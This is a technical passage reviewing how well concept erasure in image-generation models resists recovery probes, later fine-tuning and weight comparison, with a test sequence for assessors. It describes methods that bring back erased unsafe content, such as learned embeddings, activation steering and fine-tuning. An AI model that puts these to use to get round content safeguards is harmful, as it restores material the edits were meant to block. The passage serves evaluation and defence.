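Like partial generation, textual inversion and classifier guidance give the edited model information about the target. Textual inversion uses 100 pictures of the target, so if it succeeds, the model may have learned to draw a church from those pictures rather than kept the ability after editing. Classifier guidance has the same problem because its classifier has learned what a church looks like.

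The problem is worse for probes that choose the starting noise. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025) found starting noise from which edited models generate high-quality pictures of erased concepts. They used inversion, which works backwards from a picture to noise that would produce it. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the starting noise consists of 16,384 numbers, enough to carry a lot of information about a particular picture. Finding such noise doesn't by itself show that the model knows the concept, because a model that had never learned it might reproduce the same picture from suitable noise.

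To answer this objection, an assessor would apply the same probe to a retain-only model. Let $r$ be the share of attempts that produce the target. One way to express the result is

$$\frac{r_{\text{edited}}-r_{\text{retain-only}}}{r_{\text{base}}-r_{\text{retain-only}}}$$

which is zero if the edited model does no better than one without the concept, and one if it does as well as the base model. Suppose the target appears in 80% of the base model's pictures, 43% of the edited model's and 15% of the retain-only model's. The result is 28/65, or about 0.43. Without the comparison, a reader might attribute the whole 43% to retained knowledge.

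Lu and colleagues' figures allow a comparison between edited models, which is a partial substitute. The embeddings for UCE and gradient ascent were optimised with the same procedure and the same number of pictures, yet accuracy was 71.2% for UCE and 0.6% for gradient ascent. The pictures alone are therefore not enough to bring the concept back in every model. But the model edited with gradient ascent may have been too damaged to draw much at all.

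Its accuracy on unrelated concepts was 52.2%, compared with 75.0% for UCE. If general damage had reduced every accuracy by the same proportion, the optimised embedding would still have reached about 50%. The loss was therefore much heavier for the target than for other concepts on average. But it may also have been heavy for related concepts, and the model might now be unable to draw any buildings. An assessor could test this by using the same probe on a preserved concept. If textual inversion can still get the model to draw castles but not churches, the edit has affected churches in particular.

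The number of attempts also affects the result. For each prompt, Lu and colleagues' noise probe generated 24 pictures and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the target. If a model produces the target in 4.4% of pictures, as UCE did with plain prompts, the chance of at least one success in 24 independent attempts is

$$1-(1-0.044)^{24}\approx 0.66$$

The real chance would be lower, because the attempts aren't fully independent and failures tend to cluster in a few objects. Even so, repeated attempts could account for most of the probe's 21.9%. To isolate the effect of the noise, the assessor would need to give ordinary sampling the same 24 attempts.

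Two common samplers that add the usual amount of noise gave 16.9% and 18.3% for UCE, so the extra noise contributed only a few percentage points. For ESD-u, the extra noise raised accuracy from about 13% to 27.7%. Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that random noise gives the model a nonzero chance of producing the target. But the proof assumes that the edited model retains some trace of the concept, which is the point in dispute, and a nonzero chance may still be negligible.

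### An audit of internal activations

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines several such comparisons into one test, called SAE-Audit. The test uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Shi and colleagues trained the autoencoders only on the base model, then used them to compare it with its edited versions.

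The audit begins with pairs of prompts that describe the same scene and differ only in the target, for example a cat in one and a dog in the other. For each feature, it measures how much the activation changes between the two prompts, first in the base model and then in the edited one. It selects 30 features that respond strongly to the target in the base model and much less after the edit. It then combines them into a fixed direction $d$ for each of three places in the network, and adds that direction to the edited model's activations $h$ at every step:

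$$h'=h+\alpha\,d$$

The audit sets the strength $\alpha$ using a separate set of scenes and leaves the weights and prompts unchanged. As a control, the audit repeats the procedure with an equal number of randomly chosen features. Recovery counts as successful if a detector finds the target at least 20 percentage points more often than in the control and the difference is statistically significant.

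Shi and colleagues paired six erasure methods with thirteen concepts. They could test 67 of the 78 combinations, since the others had too few pictures in which the edit had worked. The audit recovered the target in 40 of the 67, including 26 of 28 for objects and nudity but only 14 of 39 for styles and copyrighted characters and logos. In models edited with UCE, the detector found the target in 100% of test pictures for bicycles, 92% for fire hydrants, 76% for cats, 15% for Van Gogh's style and 0% for Monet's. With random features, no UCE rate exceeded 5%.

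These figures are exploratory and probably too high. For each combination, Shi and colleagues reported the better of two ways to choose where in the network to intervene, and they made some decisions after seeing the test scenes. Used alone, one way succeeded in 22 combinations and the other in 37. They then ran a fresh test on cats after a UCE edit, with the procedure fixed beforehand. The detector found cats in 7 of 48 pictures (15%), and in none of 48 with random features. That difference is unlikely to be chance, but 15% is much less than 76% and below the original 20-point threshold.

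Other controls show that merely disturbing the network is not enough to explain the recoveries. Using the better of the two methods for choosing layers, the selected features produced the target in 40% of pictures on average. A direction for a different concept did so in 4%, as did the noise probe when limited to one attempt per prompt.

These controls don't show that the edited model retained the concept, because the added direction comes from the base model. Adding it could even produce the target when the prompt didn't mention it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the network may be assembling the concept from information in the direction, and that the audit doesn't establish how much the edited model has retained. Testing the same direction on a model without the concept would help, but the two models would need to share most of their training. The activations of a model trained from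 scratch would be arranged differently, so the direction might not represent the concept there.

The detector is another source of error. Some pictures contained cat fur but no cat, and some bicycle pictures had repeated frames in place of the person the prompt asked for. Three people therefore judged a sample of cat pictures. They found both a recognisable cat and the requested scene in 10 of 20 pictures with the selected features, and in 1 of 20 with random features.

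An audit that fails to recover a concept is only weak evidence that the concept is gone. The sparse features mostly failed to bring back the styles of Van Gogh, Monet and Ernst Ludwig Kirchner, but a simpler direction, the average difference between the activations for the paired prompts, restored their brushwork. Across all the style tests, this direction succeeded in 37% of pictures, compared with 24% for the sparse features. There is little evidence so far from newer models. In a small test on a version of FLUX edited with double projections, a detector found English springers in 11 of 48 pictures, compared with 8 of 48 for random features, a difference that could easily be chance.

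### A shared benchmark

Even results from the same probes are hard to compare if researchers use different prompts and settings. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library that runs twelve erasure techniques through the same procedure. Five involve fine-tuning, five act during generation, and Mansi and colleagues classify the other two, UCE and MACE, as closed-form edits. Eleven of the twelve start from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

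The library has nine measures in four groups. It tests erasure on a set of prompts for inappropriate images, then repeats the test with three methods that search for prompts likely to get past the edit. It measures image quality by the Fréchet distance, the CLIP score and TIFA, which checks how closely an image matches the details of its prompt. The last two measures check whether the model can still draw other concepts. Each run saves its full settings so others can repeat it.

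A public leaderboard compares all twelve techniques when used to erase nudity. Mansi and colleagues report significant trade-offs between erasure and picture quality, but their paper gives no scores. They plan to add larger models, more concepts, and measures of speed and memory use.

The benchmark covers the release test and adds prompt searches, which improves on plain prompts alone. But its nine measures don't include learned embeddings, partial generation, added noise or changes to activations. These omissions matter because a method like RECE, which held the prompt search to 7.2% in Lu and colleagues' study, would probably have looked fairly secure if they had tested no further.

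### A test sequence for an assessor

An assessor can start with the tests that take the least effort and stop as soon as one disproves the developer's claim. Fine-tuning the edited model is a separate test because it changes the weights.

1. Before generating any pictures, write down the claim, the detector, the pass mark and the number of attempts allowed per prompt. Keep some of the test prompts from the developer, who might otherwise tune the edit to them.

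2. Run the listed prompts with many different starting noises. Use a sampler that adds noise at each step as well as a deterministic one, since UCE did noticeably worse with the former. Have people check a sample of the pictures, including some in which the detector found nothing.

3. Compare the base and edited models on concepts close to the target and on unrelated ones. This shows what the edit cost, and the later steps need it to distinguish erasure from general damage.

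4. If the developer claims that no prompt produces the target, add synonyms, misspellings and descriptions that omit the name. Then run an automated prompt search with a fixed budget. Failure to find a working prompt supports the claim only for searches of about that size.

5. If the claim covers every input, try learned embeddings, added noise and partial generation. For partial generation, report the smallest share of steps after which the target returns. An outside assessor needs the base model for this, and for an audit like that of Shi and colleagues, but can run the other two probes with the edited model alone.

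6. When a probe recovers the target, repeat it on a model that never learned the target. If no such model exists, invent an object or a painting style that can't have been in the original training data. Teach it to one copy of the base model, erase it from that copy, and use an untaught copy for comparison. This avoids the doubt over what Stable Diffusion already knew about desert roses, although an edit may work differently on a concept that the model has only just learned.

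7. When a probe fails, use it to look for a preserved concept in the same edited model. If it fails there too, the probe may be too weak or the model too damaged for the result to count as evidence of erasure.

8. Report each probe and each concept separately, with the worst result first. In Shi and colleagues' audit of UCE, an average over the thirteen concepts would have hidden the difference between bicycles, which came back every time, and Monet's style, which never did.

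## What later fine-tuning does to the edit

People who download an open-weight model often fine-tune it, perhaps to draw in an anime style or depict their own dog. Unlike the probes in the previous section, fine-tuning changes the weights, so an edit that worked at release may stop working. Persistence is how much of the suppression survives this later training.

What a loss of suppression means depends heavily on the training material. If a model edited to suppress Van Gogh's style is fine-tuned on photographs of a dog, the return of his style would suggest that the edit was fragile. Some recovery is unsurprising after relearning, which is training on Van Gogh's own paintings, because a model can learn the style from them whether or not it knew it before.

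### What unrelated training does to an edited matrix

UCE changes only $W_K$ and $W_V$, so we can work out roughly how later training affects it. Suppose a token in a training caption has the embedding $x_j$, and let $g_j$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to that token's value. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ adds $-\eta\,g_jx_j^\top$ to the matrix. Over the whole training run, the value of the target $c$ moves by

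$$\Delta W\,c=-\eta\sum_j (x_j^\top c)\,g_j$$

A caption affects the target only as far as its tokens overlap with $c$. CLIP embeddings all overlap to some degree, so captions about dogs will probably move the value of "Van Gogh" a little. But $g_j$ comes from errors in pictures of dogs, and there is no particular reason for the sum to point back towards the target's old value. The formula is only a guide, because common training algorithms rescale the gradients, but it suggests that a UCE edit should survive unrelated training fairly well.

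The argument assumes that the text encoder stays fixed. If training also changes the encoder, the painter's name gets a new embedding, $c+\delta$, and its value becomes $Wc+W\delta$. The developer calculated the edit for $c$, so it could have little effect on the new embedding if $\delta$ is large enough.

### Training on other people and objects

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of whether erasure persists after fine-tuning. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned each edited model for 1,000 steps on material from the same broad category as the target. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained on 250 pictures of ten others. The table shows how often the target appeared before and after this training.

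| Erased | Trained on | UCE | MACE | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 celebrities | Ten other celebrities | 0.1% → 0.4% | 4.2% → 39.1% | 14.4% → 95.0% |
| Iron Man | Nine other characters | 0% → 0% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 0% → 10.0% |
| Automobiles, ships and birds | Other objects | 2.3% → 3.0% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 19.2% → 99.0% |
| Violence, hate, harassment and self-harm | Harmless scenes | 64.9% → 67.0% | 27.5% → 31.9% | 54.7% → 84.0% |

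UCE hardly changed, although it received the heaviest training. Suriyakumar and colleagues used LoRA for the other methods but full fine-tuning for UCE, because LoRA had produced no recovery there. They also trained only the cross-attention layers, where UCE makes its changes, and recognition of the 100 erased celebrities stayed at 0.1%. The formula predicts this. The last row is less encouraging than it looks, because the edit had left most of the unsafe content in place, so there was little suppression to lose.

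Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE persists because it maps a name directly to a general concept such as "a person". MACE's closed-form step edits the surrounding words and leaves the name to a later round of fine-tuning. Alternatively, ESD may weaken the network's response to names in general. Training on correctly captioned portraits would then restore that response for everyone, including the erased celebrities. The same training wouldn't help after UCE, because the network no longer receives the information that identifies the person. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

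Erased objects also appeared in pictures of something else, such as a car in response to a prompt for an airplane. With three objects erased by UCE, this happened for 0.37% of prompts after fine-tuning. It is hard to tell whether fine-tuning caused this without the rate for the base model.

The paper includes a theoretical argument that some recovery is inevitable whenever the fine-tuning gradients overlap with the erased concept. It uses a simplified model in which a single matrix $W$ predicts the noise in $x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. The gradient of the training loss is

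$$\nabla_W L=2\left(W\Sigma_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,I\right)$$

where $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of the noisy data. If an edit has set $W$ to zero along the erased directions, only the second term remains there. Any training data will therefore start to change those weights.

However, fine-tuning can change an edited weight without bringing the concept back. Suppose $\alpha_t=0.5$ and the edit erased one direction, independent of the others, in which the original data had a variance of one. The base model's best weight there is 0.71. If the fine-tuning data don't vary in that direction, the best weight is 1.41, at which the model removes everything in that direction as noise. Training would move the weight from zero, past the base model's value, to 1.41, and the concept would still be suppressed, but in a different way.

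The published bound on recovery depends on the smallest eigenvalue of a product of projections, which is zero whenever the erased concept occupies only part of the space. In that case the bound does not guarantee any recovery, and the evidence that the edit is fragile comes only from the experiments.

### Training on an anime style

In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion about closed-form edits. They report that edits generally fail to persist, even when the fine-tuning is unrelated to the edit. They tested UCE and ReFACT, which edits the text encoder, under full fine-tuning, LoRA, DreamBooth and DoRA, a LoRA variant that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately.

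For the safety test, He and colleagues used UCE to suppress unsafe content in Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained the model on 1,220 captioned pictures in the style of the manga series Naruto. They gave an unedited model the same training as a control. People judged the pictures generated from 50 prompts. In the table, "black" means that Stable Diffusion's safety filter had replaced the picture with a black image. The remaining pictures were safe or too unclear to judge.

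| Training | Unedited: unsafe | Unedited: black | Edited: unsafe | Edited: black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 8 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| LoRA | 14 | 4 | 11 | 4 |
| DoRA | 6 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Judging by the unsafe pictures alone, fine-tuning seems to remove most of the edit's effect. The edit had reduced the number of unsafe pictures from 10 to 2, but after each kind of fine-tuning the edited model produced nearly as many as the unedited one.

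The filter blacked out seven of the edited model's pictures before training and none after full fine-tuning, so some of the "new" unsafe pictures may be of a kind that was hidden before training. If we count every black image as unsafe, the edited model goes from 9 unsafe pictures to 8 after full fine-tuning and to 5 after DoRA, while the unedited model stays between 16 and 18. The filter makes mistakes, so this count is too high, but it reverses the conclusion for two of the three kinds of training.

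LoRA weakened the edit whether or not the black images are included. The count rose from 2 to 11 without them and from 9 to 15 with them. It is unclear which weights the training changed, because He et al. state in one place that LoRA and DoRA trained only the text encoder and in another that the encoder stayed frozen. If LoRA trained the encoder, it may have changed the embeddings for which UCE calculated its edit.

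On FLUX.1 [schnell], a newer model, the filter produced no black images. Before fine-tuning, the unedited model produced 11 unsafe pictures and the edited model produced 3. After the same fine-tuning, the unedited model produced 9 and the edited model 7, so the edit's advantage shrank from eight pictures to two. With only 50 prompts, however, the edited model's rise from 3 to 7 could easily be chance.

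He and colleagues also used UCE to balance the numbers of men and women in pictures of six professions. Their score is zero for equal numbers and one when every picture shows the same gender. These are the averages:

| Training | Unedited model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| LoRA | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| DoRA | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| DreamBooth | 0.78 | 0.59 |

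The edited model remained more balanced than the unedited one after every kind of training, and it became even more balanced after LoRA. He and colleagues nevertheless describe all four results as a degradation. They averaged the absolute change for each profession, so a profession that became more balanced lowered the measured persistence as much as one that became less balanced.

The individual changes are also small compared with the sampling error. With 30 pictures per profession, two independent batches from an unchanged model would often differ by 0.2 on this scale. The DreamBooth results indicate the noise more directly. According to the paper's supplement, this version trained only a new token and froze everything else, so it shouldn't have affected prompts such as "CEO", but the average change was still 0.057.

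On Stable Diffusion 1.4, ReFACT's edits to objects and public roles still worked for 82 to 84% of the edited prompts after LoRA fine-tuning, and for 75 to 82% after DoRA. On Stable Diffusion XL, the success rate for object edits was only 17 to 31% after LoRA, partly because the edits were weaker on that model even before fine-tuning. He et al. recommend UCE as the more robust method, but they tested the two methods on different tasks with different measures, so their results don't show which is more robust.

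In one experiment, they generated a picture from the same prompt after every 100 steps of DoRA training. Nudity had returned by step 800, when the anime style was also becoming prominent. They suggest this happens because individual neurons take part in several unrelated concepts, so strengthening a neuron for the new style can also strengthen the suppressed content. One prompt can't test this explanation, but the explanation is a reason to check whether suppressed content returns even when the training images seem harmless.

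### Training on close neighbours

Fine-tuning data can resemble the target without containing it. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) trained edited models on ten related concepts, one after another, with 50 generated pictures of each. When the target was golf balls, the concepts ranged from golf clubs and tees to yoga mats and piano keyboards. The researchers used negative prompts and a classifier to keep golf balls out of the training pictures. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the target before and after all ten rounds.

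| Target | Base model | UCE | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 98% | 1% → 11% | 0% → 54% |
| Dog | 100% | 0% → 5% | 18% → 100% |
| Pikachu | 100% | 0% → 2% | 0% → 39% |
| Brad Pitt | 68% | 4% → 24% | 3% → 54% |
| Lionel Messi | 71% | 24% → 36% | 8% → 55% |
| Van Gogh's style | 98% | 31% → 53% | 8% → 44% |

UCE again persisted better than ESD, but it lost more of its effect than in the tests by Suriyakumar and colleagues. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that both factors in the sum are larger for pictures of golf clubs than they would be for pictures of dogs. Captions about golf clubs overlap heavily with "golf ball", and the pictures share lawns, holes and small white objects.

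The result for Van Gogh is harder to interpret because UCE's edit was incomplete before any fine-tuning. George and colleagues count a concept as revived when a classifier recognises it in at least 30% of pictures and the CLIP score is within 0.02 of the base model's. The UCE model already met both criteria, with 31% recognition and a CLIP score of 0.34, compared with 0.35 for the base model. Fine-tuning then weakened the edit further.

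The fine-tuning material was also very close to Van Gogh's style, the target of the edit. It included Impressionism, Neo-Impressionism and "vivid and expressive landscape", and the test prompts asked for scenes such as a wheat field under swirling skies in his style. A model could learn to paint such scenes from the neighbouring styles, and the classifier might then label them as Van Gogh's. To distinguish this from recovery of the original ability, the researchers would need to give the same ten rounds of fine-tuning to a model that had never seen his work.

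### Relearning the target itself

Liu and Zhang trained edited models on the target directly. They used UCE and ESD to erase ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, then applied DreamBooth with a small set of pictures of the erased object. They also tried a reversed form of ESD, which trains the model to strengthen its response to the target's name. An image classifier gave these average accuracies:

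| Stage | UCE | ESD |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 74.88% | 74.88% |
| After the edit | 11.24% | 0.48% |
| After DreamBooth | 58.25% | 46.98% |
| After reversed ESD | 48.80% | 76.68% |

In a timing test with cassette players, each kind of training took less than seven minutes on one consumer graphics card. With modest fine-tuning, a user who has a few suitable pictures can get back much of the edited model's ability to produce these objects.

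Liu and Zhang draw a further conclusion, that the edits had left the model's internal knowledge of the objects largely intact. The DreamBooth results can't establish this, because teaching a model a subject from a few pictures is exactly what DreamBooth is for. The averages also hide results that don't look like the return of an old ability:

| Object, after UCE | Base model | Edited model | After DreamBooth |
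|---|---|---|---|
| Chain saw | 77.25% | 0% | 98.50% |
| Garbage truck | 78.75% | 11.00% | 88.00% |
| Church | 77.00% | 25.00% | 78.50% |
| Tench | 68.00% | 0% | 29.50% |
| Golf ball | 93.25% | 68.50% | 15.00% |

After fine-tuning, the chain saw score was well above the base model's, so the training must have done more than restore the original ability. The fine-tuned model produced golf balls much less often than the edited model had, which suggests that training can also damage an ability. DreamBooth brought the chain saw score to 98.50% in the model edited with UCE but only 54.25% in the one edited with ESD, so how well the model learned depended on its starting weights as well as the training pictures.

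A test of whether UCE's edit to "chain saw" persists after DreamBooth training should use "chain saw" as the prompt, because the claim is that this name stays suppressed. DreamBooth links the training pictures to a rare token, which the edit need not affect. A good picture prompted by that token shows that the denoising network can draw a chain saw, but the name could still be suppressed. If the prompt "chain saw" also produces one, the training has overcome the edit to the name.

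Reversed ESD builds its training target from a network's predictions with and without the object's name, but Liu and Zhang's notation leaves unclear whether that network is the base model or the edited one. If it is the base model, the training copies the capability from a model that never lost it, and might work equally well on a model that had never learned the object. If it is the edited model, the training amplifies a response that the edit left behind, which would be much better evidence of concealment. After UCE, reversed ESD restored French horns to 99.25% but tench only to 4.50%.

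The results for painting styles are even harder to interpret. After UCE, DreamBooth raised the CLIP similarity for Caravaggio from 0.085 to 0.884. That is nearly four times the base model's score of 0.233, so DreamBooth can't simply have restored the earlier state. The model may have copied its training pictures closely, or the scores may not be on the same scale.

### Comparing with a model that never knew the concept

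The edited model's 98.50% is hard to interpret without knowing how well a model that had never learned about chain saws would draw them after the same DreamBooth training. If that model reached only 20%, most of the edited model's score would depend on something the edit had left in place.

A single score after a fixed number of steps can hide the difference, because both models may have had time to learn the object thoroughly. It is more informative to measure how quickly they learn. Let $n$ be the number of steps a model needs before the target appears in, say, half of its pictures. The saving due to earlier knowledge is

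$$s=1-\frac{n_{\text{edited}}}{n_{\text{never trained}}}$$

In the earlier example of 50 steps against 500, $s$ is 0.9. A value of zero would mean that the edited model learns the target as if it were new, and a negative value would mean that the edit made the target harder to learn than an unfamiliar object.

Both models should receive the same pictures and settings, over several runs with different random seeds. Two further comparisons would help to explain the result:

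- **The base model with the same training.** If DreamBooth also reduces the base model's golf balls to 15%, the drop comes from the training and has nothing to do with the edit.
- **A new subject for both models.** The edit may have changed how fast the model learns anything at all. If the edited model is equally quick to learn an object that neither model knows, its speed on chain saws is no evidence of retained knowledge.

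The never-trained model has to resemble the edited one in other respects, or the comparison will mix up the effect of training on chain saws with the effects of other differences in training. Using the invented object from the test sequence above meets this requirement without a second full training run.

Even perfect unlearning would not prevent relearning. To block relearning, a developer has to make the edited model worse at learning the target than a model that never knew it, which means $s$ in the formula must be negative.

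### Training a model to resist later training

ResAlign is a defence that anticipates later fine-tuning while the developer is suppressing the target. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, describe it as combining Moreau envelopes, implicit differentiation and meta-learning. Broadly, it chooses weights according to how the model will behave after someone else has trained it.

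Simulating every step of that training would take a lot of computation. A Moreau envelope replaces it with one optimisation problem, in which the user lowers the fine-tuning loss without moving far from the released weights $\theta$:

$$w^*(\theta)=\arg\min_w\;L_{\text{tune}}(w)+\frac{1}{2\rho}\lVert w-\theta\rVert^2$$

A larger $\rho$ allows the user to move further. At the minimum, $\nabla L_{\text{tune}}(w^*)+(w^*-\theta)/\rho=0$. Differentiating this with respect to $\theta$ gives

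$$\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial\theta}=(I+\rho H)^{-1}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss at $w^*$. The formula tells the developer how a change to the released weights will affect the weights after fine-tuning. Along a direction in which the loss is flat, the whole change survives. If the loss curves so steeply that $\rho H$ equals 9 in that direction, only a tenth of it survives. The developer can therefore adjust $\theta$ to suppress the target in $w^*$ as well as at release. Meta-learning repeats the exercise for several fine-tuning configurations, so the result depends less on any one of them.

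Li and colleagues object that ResAlign still relies on representative examples of fine-tuning and may cope less well with unfamiliar ones. Training on unrelated images, such as dogs, is also easier to anticipate than training on the target. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) addresses the harder problem of preventing a model from relearning what it has unlearned, and *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) has a similar goal. Both methods should be tested against the never-trained control, since slow recovery of a concept is impressive only if a model that had never seen the concept would learn it faster or about as fast.

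Attention layers divide their queries, keys and values among several heads, which work in parallel. Li and colleagues' own method, Stable-Head-Aware Concept Erasure (SHACE), identifies the heads that change little during ordinary fine-tuning and leaves them out of the edit.

To find them, the developer fine-tunes the base model on unrelated subjects, such as a backpack and a toy car, with DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion, which trains a small part of the network to link new words with new subjects. For each head, SHACE finds the eight main directions of its output before training, $U_0$, and after some number of steps, $U_s$. Their similarity is

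$$\mathrm{Sim}=\frac{\lVert U_0^\top U_s\rVert_F^2}{8}$$

which is one if the two sets span the same space and zero if they are at right angles. SHACE also checks that the size of the output stays about the same. It then suppresses the target with an objective like ESD's, supported by varied prompts and generated pictures of the target, but freezes the weights of the 30 most stable cross-attention heads.

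In the main test, Li and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion 1.5 to conceal its ability to generate guns, then fine-tuned it for 200 steps on four photographs of a dog. The table shows how often ordinary prompts still produced a gun.

| Method | Before | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 6% | 10% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 4% | 8% |
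| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 2% | 2% |

SHACE had the lowest rate throughout, but UCE's rate changed least after DreamBooth. Most of the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 pictures per test, so UCE's rise from 8% to 10% may be a single picture. SHACE's advantage was clearer against automated searches for prompts that get past the edit. DreamBooth raised the success rate of one such search from 36% to 48% for UCE and from 10% to 16% for SHACE. SHACE also held up under two fine-tuning methods that had not been used to choose the heads. Its rate on ordinary prompts was 4% after each, compared with 14% and 12% for ResAlign.

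The explanation for SHACE's success is less secure than the success itself. With no protected heads, DreamBooth raised the rate for guns from 0% to 34%, so protecting heads clearly helped. But it hardly mattered which ones:

| Heads left out of the edit | Ordinary prompts | Prompt search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 34% | 4% → 44% |
| 30 most stable | 0% → 6% | 10% → 16% |
| 30 at random | 2% → 4% | 34% → 42% |
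| 30 least stable | 0% → 4% | 28% → 38% |

On ordinary prompts, protecting the least stable heads worked as well as protecting the most stable. Protecting the stable heads worked much better against the prompt search, but most of that advantage existed before fine-tuning. The later increases were 6, 8 and 10 percentage points. Keeping any 30 heads out of the edit seems to improve persistence, and choosing stable ones seems mainly to make the original suppression harder to get around.

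Whether an edit to a head lasts may depend on why fine-tuning hardly changes that head. The mathematics behind ResAlign suggests two possible reasons. The fine-tuning loss may be flat around the head's current position, in which case training would barely move an edited head and the edit would survive. Or the loss may be steep there, in which case training would pull an edited head back towards its old position. SHACE's advice makes sense in the steep case, but its stability score doesn't distinguish the two cases because it is measured from a base model, where the head is already in its old position.

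ResAlign and SHACE both rely on training, so they are slower than a closed-form edit. When Li and colleagues added head protection to ESD, the rate for guns after DreamBooth fell from 24% to 10%. A developer could try something similar with UCE, because its formula calculates each row of $W_K$ and $W_V$ separately and each head has its own rows. But the protected heads would respond to "gun" exactly as before, so the edit might leave too much of the target in place.

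Li and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that SHACE, like other methods that edit weights, has no general guarantee against relearning. All their persistence tests used training material unrelated to the target.

### Why the results for UCE differ

Some of the disagreement about UCE comes from the choice of target. Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style and nudity, then ran the same fine-tuning on dog photographs. With DreamBooth, UCE's rate for Van Gogh stayed at 2%, while its rate for nudity rose from 28% to 54%. LoRA and Custom Diffusion gave similar results. Since the training was the same, the difference must come from the targets and the prompts used to test them.

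The Van Gogh prompts named him, but many of the nudity prompts asked for something like an oil painting of a full-length figure without mentioning nudity. UCE affects such prompts only weakly, so a small shift may be enough to cancel the effect. This would also explain why He and colleagues, who tested broad categories of unsafe content, found more recovery than Suriyakumar and colleagues, who tested named celebrities and objects.

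The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the training images. UCE's suppression of Van Gogh survived training on photographs of a dog in one study but weakened after training on neighbouring styles in another, although the edit in the second study was poor from the start. For objects, the rise was less than one percentage point after training on other objects, ten points for golf balls after training on neighbouring concepts, and 47 points on average after DreamBooth with pictures of the erased objects themselves. These studies used different classifiers and amounts of training, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable, but the rise was larger when the training images were closer to the erased object, as we would expect.

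A developer could reasonably expect UCE's suppression of a particular name or object to survive ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated pictures, at least on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, the models used in most of these tests. The evidence doesn't support expecting this for broad categories of content. There is too little evidence either way on newer models, and the 50 prompts on FLUX are a reason for caution.

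Anyone who fine-tunes an edited model for a legitimate purpose can test it again afterwards and repeat the edit if necessary, as He and colleagues recommend. Repeating the edit is quick with UCE, though the developer must recalculate the embeddings if the text encoder has changed. These steps don't protect against a user who wants the target back, and such a user may not need to fine-tune at all if the base weights are available or can be reconstructed.

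## What the edited weights reveal and whether the originals can be recovered

How much an edit protects against a determined user depends on who has the base weights or can reconstruct them.

If the base model is public, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 is, anyone can run it instead of the edited copy. The edit then protects only the people who run the edited copy, such as pupils whose school has installed it. If the developer withholds the base weights but releases several models derived from them, perhaps one for photographs and another for anime, an outsider may be able to recover the base weights by comparing those models. An outsider has the least information when the developer withholds the base weights and releases only one edited model. That requires suppressing the concept before the first release, as Black Forest Labs did with FLUX.2 [dev].

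If the base model is public, no one needs to recover the original weights. Comparing them with the edited weights can show which concepts the developer chose to suppress.

### The trace of a closed-form edit

The edit footprint is the difference between the edited and base weights, $\Delta W=W-W_{\text{old}}$. For UCE, the change given earlier for one target becomes a sum over all the targets:

$$\Delta W=\sum_{c\in E}(v^*-W_{\text{old}}c)\,c^\top N^{-1}$$

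where $N$ is again the matrix of overlaps. Each term is a single column times a single row, so the rank of $\Delta W$ is at most the number of edited embeddings. An arbitrary change to one of these matrices could have a rank in the hundreds, but if UCE edits three embeddings, the rank is at most three.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the base matrix was the identity, so the footprint is

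$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\1&0.25\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0.75\\1&-0.75\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

The column $(-1,1)$ is the shift from the target's old value to the anchor's. The row $(1,-0.75)$ determines how much of that shift each word receives. The preserved concept $(0.6,0.8)$ receives $0.6-0.6=0$, so the footprint maps it to zero.

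The formula has tilted the row away from the preserved concept, so it isn't quite the target's embedding, $(1,0)$. Without preserved concepts, the row for a single target is a multiple of the target's embedding, as it was with TIME. Gandikota and colleagues used no list of preserved concepts in their object test, so anyone who compared one of those edited models with the base model could recover the direction of the erased word's embedding. The same direction appears in all 32 key and value matrices.

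The rank of the weight change is only a rough guide to the number of erased concepts. Editing both words of "cassette player" can add two to the rank, and if the developer stores the weights at low precision, rounding adds small changes in every direction. OCE, another editing method, rotates the whole matrix, so the change it makes can have a high rank even for one target.

### Naming the erased concepts

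*Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACER, which uses the changes in a model's weights to list the concepts that were edited. TRACER requires the base weights, the edited weights and a vocabulary of candidate words. It doesn't require knowing which editing method the developer used, and it generates no images.

TRACER combines the footprints of the changed matrices and finds the candidate word that accounts for the largest share of the change. It then finds the word that best explains what remains, and estimates the number of erased concepts from the point where the remaining candidates stop standing out. In the two-dimensional example, the target's direction accounts for 64% of the squared size of the change, the anchor's for 36% and the preserved concept's for none. The near-synonym's direction accounts for only 8%, although it is close to the target's.

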